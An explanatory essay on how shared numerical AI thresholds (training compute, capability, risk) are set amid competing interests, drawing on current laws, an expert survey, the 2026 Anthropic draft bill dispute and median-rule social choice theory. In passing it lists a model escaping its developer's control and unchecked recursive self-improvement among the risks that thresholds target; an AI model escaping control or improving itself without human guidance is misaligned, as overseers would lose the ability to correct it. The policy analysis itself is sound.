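# Setting shared numerical risk thresholds for AI from the reports of interested parties

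## The problem: one number, many interested parties

In AI regulation, a threshold is a number, set in advance, that triggers a duty (such as a safety test) or a ban once an AI system crosses it. The European Union and three American states now have such numbers in their laws on the most capable AI models. AI companies have others in their internal safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

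The interested parties have different stakes in where the number is set. A company that trains large models pays for every test the number triggers. A regulator takes the blame if a dangerous model falls below it, and members of the public would live with the harm but pay little of the cost of testing. If someone combines the numbers they each ask for, each has a motive to give whatever answer moves the result in its favor, even if it believes a different number is right. Economists and philosophers who work on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, have looked for procedures that remove this motive. How far their results apply to AI depends partly on what the number measures.

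### Compute, capability and risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a practical reason to fix the number beforehand in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Safeguards against the misuse of AI for biological weapons or serious hacking can take a long time and a lot of money to build, so developers and regulators need to know early when they will want them. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI add that a limit set before the decision leaves less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A company that has already paid for an expensive training run is badly placed to judge whether the result is too dangerous to sell.

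A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before a model exists. But it is only a proxy for danger, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists several reasons it is becoming a less reliable one. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, passes on much of the large model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their calculating after training, when they answer a question. Two models of equal ability can therefore fall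 on opposite sides of the threshold. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system able to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. When the Forum wrote in February 2025, company safety policies used capability thresholds more than any other kind. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, pairs particular capabilities with particular safety measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is, but a test of what a model can do may miss how people will use it after release.

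A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. The clearest working examples come from outside AI. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI version, in which the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have such limits. The obstacle is that AI risks are hard to estimate, because AI lacks aviation's decades of data on failures that engineers understand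 well and has no settled list of ways to fail.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides what risk is tolerable. Analysts then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and specify the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. The company uses the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, and the risk threshold justifies it. The resulting number looks technical but depends on judgments that no measurement settles: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty in all of it. Reasonable people would differ over these judgments even if nobody had money at stake. There is also disagreement over who should make them. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to do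 so, while the Forum wants a discussion that includes parties from across the industry.

### The figures now in law

Legislators have mostly chosen compute. The figures stood as follows in late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation compared the laws.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who bears the duties | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers of general-purpose models above the figure, unless they rebut the presumption of risk | An amending law took effect on 27 July and left the figure alone |
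| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers above the figure; the strictest rules apply only to those with revenue over about $500 million a year | Figure unchanged as of August |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | March amendments dropped a $100 million floor on compute cost and the coverage of distilled models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | Governor signed it on 6 July |

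The European threshold is set in the European Union's *Article 51*, part of the AI Act, which treats a model above 10^25 FLOP as having "high-impact capabilities" and therefore posing systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission may designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Enforcement of the rules on such models began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed duties for other AI systems but did not change Article 51. The Commission can revise the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. It appears not to have done so yet, despite calls for an update that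 Bertuzzi described in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission had also not asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note by the Parliament's staff.

The three American laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers that cross them mainly have to disclose information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the states, describes laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts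 AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits follow later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would put the same compute figure, 10^26, into federal law.

None of these figures came from the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend. The Biden administration introduced 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it or for the European threshold. The first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so an unchanged threshold will cover more companies every year. The Center wants to keep the category small and treats this growth as a defect,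 but someone who worries more about missed dangers could welcome it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding American state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Developers may have got the laws they asked for, or legislators may have been wary of requiring what nobody had tried. Either explanation fits the outcome. One problem with setting numbers through ordinary lobbying is that it is hard to tell afterwards what each party wanted and how much of it they got.

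### Five participants and a choice rule

In an invented example, five participants have to agree on one compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a developer must test a model before releasing it. The threshold can be anywhere from 10^23 to 10^28 FLOP, a range that includes every figure now in law. The lower the threshold, the more models must be tested. Each participant has a peak, the threshold it truly likes best. The table gives these peaks as powers of ten, so 25 stands for 10^25. The last two columns show how much each participant would dislike the European and American thresholds.

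| Participant | Peak | Dislike of 25 | Dislike of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Regulator | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Lab A | 26.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lab B | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab C | 27 | 2 | 1 |

A participant's dislike of an outcome, or loss, is |*x* − *p*|, where *x* is the outcome and *p* is the participant's peak, both written as exponents of ten. Lab A's peak of 26.5, for example, is about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Powers of ten suit the subject because developers think of training runs in multiples. In raw FLOP, thresholds of 10^26 and 10^24 are almost equally far from Lab B's peak of 10^27, because both are small beside it, even though the lower threshold could cover many more models. In exponents, the distances are 1 and 3.

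Preferences of this shape are single-peaked, meaning that an outcome gets worse for the participant the further it is from the peak on either side. The regulator, with a peak of 25, prefers 26 to 27 and 24 to 23. Single-peakedness alone doesn't determine how the regulator ranks 24 against 26, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak. A cautious regulator might dislike 26 far more. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example also assumes that outcomes equally far from the peak are equally bad, which is probably false for most real regulators.

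A participant's report is the number it says it prefers. This may differ from its peak, the number it actually prefers, and nobody else can tell whether it does. A choice rule is a fixed procedure that turns all the reports into one number. The participants know the rule before they report, so they can work out how a report might affect the outcome. If Lab A wants 26.5 but expects a high report to raise the outcome, it may report 28.

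A choice rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This means that for any participant, any peak it might have, and any reports from the other four, honest or not, reporting its peak gives that participant an outcome at least as good as any other report would. A weaker standard would require only that no participant can gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest. Lab A would then still have to guess whether Labs B and C were exaggerating, which it doesn't need to do under a strategyproof rule.

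Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. A rule that ignores every report and always returns the same number is strategyproof, because no lie can change the result. So is a rule that always adopts one named participant's report, because that participant has no reason to lie and the others have no influence. The more interesting rules give everyone some say and still leave nobody a reason to misreport. The best known of these is the median rule, which picks the middle report.

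### Wishes, knowledge and measurements

The definition covers one kind of dishonesty, and parties to a dispute over AI limits have at least two more available.

A participant can lie about what it wants. Lab A did so when it reported 28, and a citizens' panel would do so if it reported 23 but would be content with 24. No auditor can expose such a lie, because a preference leaves no record that an outsider could check, so the only remedy is a rule under which the participant gains nothing by lying.

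A party can also mislead others about what it knows. Suppose Lab B has found in private tests that models of only 10^25 FLOP can already help intruders break into computer networks. If the regulator and the panel knew this, they might want a lower threshold. Lab B can report its own preferred threshold truthfully and still influence theirs by withholding the finding. An official who overstates a danger may likewise persuade the panel to prefer a stricter threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's law by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, starts from the fact that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore leaves them to design their own risk practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

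The last way a participant can influence the outcome is through its own measurements, after the threshold is set. A developer has to state how much compute a training run used, how a model scored on a test, or how likely it is to cause harm, and the answer decides whether the duty applies. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. How serious this is depends on the kind of threshold. A training run leaves traces in hardware and electricity bills, from which an auditor with access could reconstruct the FLOP count. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on so many judgments that a company could lower it without writing anything an auditor would call false. The closer the number comes to what people care about, the more it depends on the word of the party it is meant to restrain. The usual ranking of thresholds,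 with risk as the ideal and compute as the crude substitute, tends to hide this trade-off. However, a developer can also avoid a compute threshold without lying, by distilling a capable model into a small one and reporting a figure below the threshold.

A strategyproof rule addresses only the first of these problems. It can ensure that Lab A gains nothing by reporting 28 instead of the threshold it actually prefers, but it gives Lab B no reason to publish its test results and doesn't affect whether Lab C has counted its own FLOP correctly.

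## What labs, officials and the public ask for

If people's views on thresholds follow their interests, those who would pay for safety tests should want fewer of them. A survey from autumn 2024 partly tests this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, most from a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The rest were AI researchers from outside that network. In all, 166 people took part, though not all of them answered every question. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the participants.

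The participants read 98 statements and marked each on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered who should set thresholds, what they should measure and what should happen when a model crosses one. The survey did not collect preferred numbers, so it contains no reports of the kind a choice rule takes as input, but it does show whom the experts trust and how far the sectors disagree.

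The experts opposed letting companies or governments set thresholds alone. Having companies set them by themselves got the lowest average score in the survey (-1.43). Leaving it to companies for now and to governments later scored -1.03, and governments alone scored -0.42. The experts preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds. That statement averaged 1.54, the second-highest score of the 98, though it is easy to accept because it describes only a possibility. A more pointed statement, that companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold, still averaged 1.44.

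Asked who should advise, participants favored academic and research institutions most (1.43) and the general public least (0.66), with AI companies in between (1.12). Some were cautious about involving the public because they thought most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. But about a quarter of the participants were academics, and experts may be no better than companies at noticing when a principle favors people like them.

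Many of the experts would also have objected to a single shared number. They leaned against using only one compute threshold (-0.53) or only one threshold for unacceptable risk (-0.67), and they wanted different risk thresholds for different harms (1.22). They were lukewarm about numerical thresholds in general (0.62), and about a third took no side on that question, more than on any other.

### Where the private sector differed

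Schuett and colleagues compared the private sector with everyone else. These were the widest gaps they reported.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available | -0.417 | 0.515 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
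| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 |

The gap on compute is almost a full step on the scale. Both it and the gap on notifying a public body are in the direction self-interest would predict. The gap on the limits of testing is harder to interpret. People in companies that run the tests may have good grounds for trusting them more, or they may want regulators to accept the results.

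All five private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12 and all five of the others are multiples of 1/33, so the comparison may rest on as few as 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. "Private sector" also includes many firms that will never train a model near a compute threshold. The table groups officials with academics and campaigners, so it can't show whether regulators lean the opposite way from the private sector.

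Still, these answers are probably sincere. They were anonymous by default and decided nothing, so participants had little to gain by exaggerating. If so, people in business hold somewhat different views about thresholds even when no threshold is at stake, and a rule that removes the motive to lie won't remove that difference.

### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is the same as the European one and a tenth of the figure in the three American state laws.

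When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. By June 2026 it was recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 in a policy framework, where it also said it expected the compute needed to train a dangerous model to fall over time (Anthropic, 2026). Both positions are consistent with a sincere worry about missing dangerous models, though the 2025 statement was a comment on somebody else's bill and may not have reflected Anthropic's own preference.

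David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, led the criticism of the lower figure. In a post asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier, he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the proposed threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, which he placed near 10^27. He warned that small developers would have to pay for rules meant for the most advanced systems, while rich labs could absorb the cost.

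Whether startups would pay depends on a second condition in Anthropic's June framework, which covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who described the bill as representing the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps both conditions, a startup with a 10^25 model and $20 million in revenue would pay nothing. Sacks did write "eventually", and a successful startup may pass $500 million, but by then it would no longer be the kind of small firm the objection is about.

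Sacks's claim about 10^27 also seems to conflict with a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Both could be right if other labs train much larger models or if the biggest Claude models are exceptions. But if McCandlish is right, the threshold in the state laws doesn't cover most of the models from one of the leading companies, which is a strong argument for a lower figure or a measure other than compute. It also suggests that Anthropic isn't choosing numbers to exempt its own models, since 10^26 would have exempted more of them. However, this evidence comes from Anthropic's own count of its training runs.

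### What critics say each side wants

If Sacks is right, Anthropic would gain from a low threshold, because fixed costs weigh more on its smaller rivals. Others had made similar accusations before the draft leaked. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Earlier that year, Scientific American had reported that skeptics saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing toward it.

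Sacks is open to the same suspicion, because venture capitalists make money when startups grow and a higher threshold would exempt more startups. This doesn't show that his estimate of the frontier is wrong.

Advocates of stricter safety rules criticized Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft reads like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Hashim objected to the bill's duties more than to its numerical threshold. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards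 for evaluators.

Sacks and Hashim can both be right about the draft, because a bill with a low threshold and light duties would cover many companies without burdening the largest ones much. Anthropic's motives are hard to test, since critics can find a selfish reason for almost any threshold it might propose. They can say that a very low one would burden its rivals, or that a very high one would exempt Anthropic itself.

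Anthropic's reply is more useful because it concerns what the company wants. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft translated its June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would ultimately like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, which may fall short of its ideal, but he objected to starting negotiations with such a weak bill. On either account, the draft is a poor guide to what Anthropic would most prefer. It is closer to an opening bid, which allows for what the company expects Congress to accept.

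AI companies don't form a single bloc either. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology firms over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. The proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Modeling "the labs" as one participant with one peak would hide this disagreement.

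### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

The draft also sets numerical thresholds for when the government may block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures follow California's AI laws. TechSpot mocked them for apparently allowing $999 million in damage and 49 deaths.

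That joke could be made about any fixed limit. A more serious gap is that the draft puts numbers on the severity of the harm but not on its probability, and a full risk threshold needs both. In Stanciuc's summary, the harm need only be "foreseeable and imminent". Two judges could agree that a model might kill 60 people and still disagree over whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of it this year counts as imminent.

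A judge would make the decision, since the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. People who accept the same casualty figure could therefore still want very different laws.

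### Fourteen days alone, ninety together

In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a federal law that would slow the industry. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

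Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to improve later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow longer.

Amodei's essay suggests why a company that thinks a 60-day wait is necessary doesn't simply wait 60 days, in a passage about a different delay. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that waited 90 days by itself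 after each major model could lose most of its lead. If every company waited 90 days, the whole field would slow down and none would fall behind the others for being careful.

Anthropic could therefore honestly prefer 75 days as a common rule and 14 days when acting alone. Only the 75-day figure is a report about the shared number, and the 14-day figure doesn't contradict it. Critics who treat a company's own conduct as its true preference are confusing what it would do alone with the rule it wants for everyone.

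Anthropic's interests still matter, because a common waiting period could either protect or erode the leader's position. Anthropic's own rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would hold back whoever is ahead and let the others catch up. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because the company gave something up by waiting. Even the delay isn't conclusive, since Anthropic also has commercial reasons to prevent theft of its models.

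### Honest people with different numbers

Two parties may ask for different risk thresholds in good faith because they are in different positions in a race, disagree about the danger, or stand to lose different amounts.

Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. The test is worth its price when the chance of danger is above 1 in 500. A regulator who puts the chance at 1 in 100 wants a threshold low enough to include this model, while a lab that puts it at 1 in 10,000 wants a higher one. Their disagreement is factual, so more evidence might resolve it.

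Now suppose that the lab accepts the regulator's estimate, but would pay for the test and bear only a tenth of any damage. Its expected loss without the test is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million, which is still less than the test costs, so it still prefers the higher threshold. The lab would change its mind if a law made it liable for all of the damage, but not if it were only shown more evidence about the model.

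This second lab is selfish, but it is truthful if it reports the threshold it prefers. Much of the argument about Anthropic and Sacks confuses selfishness with misreporting. A party's interest in a threshold might explain why it prefers that threshold, but is little evidence of whether it reported its preference accurately. A strategyproof rule secures only accurate reporting and does not correct selfish or mistaken preferences.

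The public record of the 2026 dispute contains no clear case of exaggeration. Anthropic moved from 10^26 to 10^25, but changes in the models and the politics over the same period could also explain that move.

### The public's answers

Members of the public have had less chance than companies to propose a numerical threshold. Alongside their expert survey, Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation on an OECD website from July to October 2024. It drew 45 people, at least three of whom also took part in the survey. The organizers had advertised it by email, on LinkedIn and in a blog post, so the participants were probably more like the experts than like the public.

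The consultation had six open questions, which covered whether compute thresholds are appropriate, what other kinds of threshold might be valuable, how governments or companies could set specific thresholds, and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds only in combination with other kinds. Three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed using them. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one person objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

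None of the six questions asked what level of risk a participant would accept. A usable question would have to specify the harm, the period and the benefit. It could ask, for example, what yearly chance of an AI accident killing more than 50 people someone would accept in exchange for better medicine. A poll on whether AI needs stricter regulation can't replace such a question, because two people who both say yes may differ a thousandfold in the risk they would accept. Another approach is to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving. The experts were almost exactly neutral on using this method to set AI thresholds (-0.02).

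State legislators settled on the 10^26 figure in the autumn dispute through ordinary lawmaking, and Anthropic picked 10^25 for its own framework. Neither number came from applying a formula to the parties' reports. The panels that the experts favored would include more of the interested parties. But the statement the experts endorsed doesn't specify how a panel whose members want 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 should arrive at one figure, and the method determines whether members have a reason to exaggerate.

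## Why the median resists misreporting

Some rules for choosing among three or more options let a group's members rank the options in any order and allow every option to win. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always adopts the same member's favorite. Any other rule of this kind gives some member a reason to misreport in at least one situation.

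The theorem assumes that the options can be ranked in any order, but preferences over a threshold are more restricted. A lab that likes 10^27 FLOP best is unlikely to like 10^23 second best and 10^26 least. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the number of single-peaked rankings of *m* options as 2^(*m*−1). If the options were the six whole powers of ten from 10^23 to 10^28, only 32 of the 720 possible rankings would be single-peaked. When only single-peaked rankings are allowed, the impossibility disappears, and the median rule is one of the strategyproof rules available.

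### The proof

Suppose one of five participants honestly reports its peak, *p*, and the median of the five reports is *m*. Because *m* is the middle report, at least three reports are at or below it and at least three are at or above it. The participant's peak *p* can be equal to *m*, below it, or above it.

1. If *p* equals *m*, the participant already has its favorite number and can't do better.
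2. If *p* is below *m*, the participant would like a lower outcome. But its report already counts among those below *m*. If it reports something lower still, or any other number up to *m*, there are still three reports on each side and the median stays where it was. If it reports a number above *m*, there is one report fewer at or below *m*, so the median either stays put or rises. A rise takes the outcome further from *p* on the same side, which is worse under single-peaked preferences.
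3. If *p* is above *m*, the same argument runs in the other direction. The participant can lower the median but can't raise it.

So by misreporting, a participant can move the median only away from its own peak. This holds for any odd number of participants, whether or not the others are honest. It also doesn't depend on the example's assumption that participants dislike a threshold above their peak as much as one the same distance below it.

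In the five-participant example the peaks, as powers of ten, are 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27, so the median is 26.5.

| Misreport | Reports in order | Median | Loss of the one who misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 25, 26.5, 27, 27 | 26.5 | – |
| Lab C reports 28 | 24, 25, 26.5, 27, 28 | 26.5 | Stays at 0.5 |
| Lab C reports 26 | 24, 25, 26, 26.5, 27 | 26 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| Panel reports 23 | 23, 25, 26.5, 27, 27 | 26.5 | Stays at 2.5 |
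| Panel reports 27 | 25, 26.5, 27, 27, 27 | 27 | Rises from 2.5 to 3 |

Any number Lab A reports between 25 and 27 becomes the threshold, so it has more influence than any other party. But it gains nothing by lying, because an honest report sets the threshold at exactly the number the lab wants.

Reporting 28 doesn't hurt Lab C, however, since strategyproofness doesn't require that a lie leave the liar worse off. If the reports are public, Lab C might ask for 28 to please its investors, or the panel might ask for 23 to look tough. The median would be the same, but anyone who took the published reports for the participants' real peaks would be mistaken.

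The proof also does not solve the problems of knowledge and measurement. The regulator can report honestly but be mistaken about the danger, and Labs B and C, which wanted 27, still have a motive to undercount their FLOP once the threshold is 26.5.

### Groups and side payments

No group of participants can make all its members better off by misreporting together. To push the median above 26.5, at least one participant who reports 26.5 or lower would have to report a higher number. Only the panel, the regulator and Lab A could do that, and all three prefer 26.5 to anything above it. Similarly, only the three labs could push the median down, and none of them would want to. Economists call this resistance to joint misreporting group strategyproofness. Weymark (2011) points out in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that, on the full range of single-peaked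 preferences, it holds whenever ordinary strategyproofness does.

The result assumes that participants care only about the threshold. But Labs B and C could pay Lab A to report 27. Labs B and C would each gain 0.5 and Lab A would lose 0.5, so they could agree on a payment that benefits all three. The rule doesn't prevent this, so a body that used it would need to ban such payments and be able to detect them.

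The argument about groups also shows that 26.5 would win a majority vote against any other number. The panel, the regulator and Lab A would vote for it against anything higher, and the three labs would vote for it against anything lower. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median always has this property when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. If preferences aren't single-peaked, there may be no such winner, because majorities can prefer one number to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

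### Moulin's theorem

Support for the median is older than these proofs. In *One Vote, One Value* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton considered how a jury should agree on a sum for damages. According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he thought the median far more reliable than the average for such purposes. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin took up a question Galton had not asked, which other rules might do as well, and found every strategyproof rule of a certain kind. Moulin's theorem, in the modern form that Weymark proves, has two parts.

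1. Suppose there are *n* participants, who may have any single-peaked preferences. A choice rule based only on their peaks is anonymous and strategyproof exactly when there are *n* + 1 fixed reports such that the outcome is always the median of the *n* participants' reports and the *n* + 1 fixed ones.
2. If the rule must also be Pareto efficient, the same is true with *n* − 1 fixed reports.

The first kind of rule is med(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ) and the second is med(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁), where each *r* is a participant's report and each *a* is a fixed one.

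A fixed report is a number that the designers write into the rule in advance. Researchers call it a phantom voter because the rule treats it like a participant's report. Rules of this form are generalized median rules. With five participants, a rule under the first part of the theorem has six fixed reports, for a total of eleven numbers, and a rule under the second part has four, for a total of nine. Both totals are odd for any *n*, so there is always a middle number.

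A rule is based only on peaks if it ignores everything else about what participants want. A legislature that votes between 10^25 and 10^26, with nothing in between, uses a different kind of rule, because a member whose peak is 10^25.4 might prefer either figure, and the peak alone doesn't determine which. Weymark shows that a strategyproof rule depends only on peaks if and only if its possible outcomes have no such gaps.

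A rule is anonymous if swapping two participants' reports never changes the outcome. This excludes dictatorship and any rule that counts the regulator's report twice. Anonymity is a limited kind of fairness. In the example, three of the five participants are labs, so the median can never be lower than the lowest number a lab reports. A panel that represents millions of people also counts for only as much as Lab C.

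An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other number would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. For single-peaked preferences, this means that the outcome lies between the lowest and highest peaks, here 24 and 27. A threshold of 28 is not efficient, because all five participants would prefer 27.

### Where the fixed reports come from

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains the theorem by starting from the most extreme reports. Suppose that each of the five participants reports either 23 or 28, the ends of the permitted range. Under an anonymous rule, the outcome then depends only on how many report 28. That number can be anything from zero to five, so the rule has to specify six outcomes, which are the fixed reports.

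These six numbers also constrain the outcome in every other case. Suppose a participant reports a number above the outcome and then switches to 28. If the switch raised the outcome, a participant whose peak was the first number could gain by exaggerating. If it lowered the outcome, a participant whose peak was 28 could gain by reporting the first number. A strategyproof rule allows neither gain, so the switch leaves the outcome unchanged. The same is true when a participant who reports a number below the outcome switches to 23. Every report above the outcome can therefore be moved to 28, and every report below it to 23, without changing the outcome. If no participant reported the outcome itself, all five reports are now extreme, so the outcome must be one of the six numbers. If some participant did report it, a similar argument shows that it lies between two of them.

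Pareto efficiency reduces the number of fixed reports from six to four. In two of the six cases, it determines the outcome, which must be 23 when all five participants report 23 and 28 when all report 28. These cases place one fixed report at each end of the range, and the two cancel out in the median.

A body might want to keep all six fixed reports, because the outcome then can't fall below the lowest of them or rise above the highest. With three at 25 and three at 26, the European and American figures, the result is the participants' own median if it lies between the two, and otherwise whichever figure is closer. In the example the result is 26. If all five participants wanted 27 they would still get 26, which is inefficient for those five. But the people a dangerous model would harm may not be among the five, and a legislature could reasonably set limits on their behalf. If all six fixed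 reports are the same number, that number is the result whatever the participants report.

### Five ranks and an even spread

With four fixed reports, the outcome is the fifth lowest of nine numbers. The table shows the outcome for several choices of fixed reports, with the honest reports kept at 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27.

| Fixed reports | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 24 | Picks the lowest report |
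| 23, 23, 23, 28 | 25 | Picks the second lowest |
| 23, 23, 28, 28 | 26.5 | Picks the median |
| 23, 28, 28, 28 | 27 | Picks the second highest |
| 28, 28, 28, 28 | 27 | Picks the highest |
| 24, 25, 26, 27 | 26 | Evenly spaced rule |

When all the fixed reports sit at the ends of the range, the rule always picks the report at the same rank. Moving one fixed report from 28 to 23 shifts the choice down one rank. Even the rule that picks the lowest report is strategyproof, although it lets one cautious participant decide for everybody. That participant gets its peak, so it has no reason to lie. The others want a higher threshold, but misreporting could only lower it.

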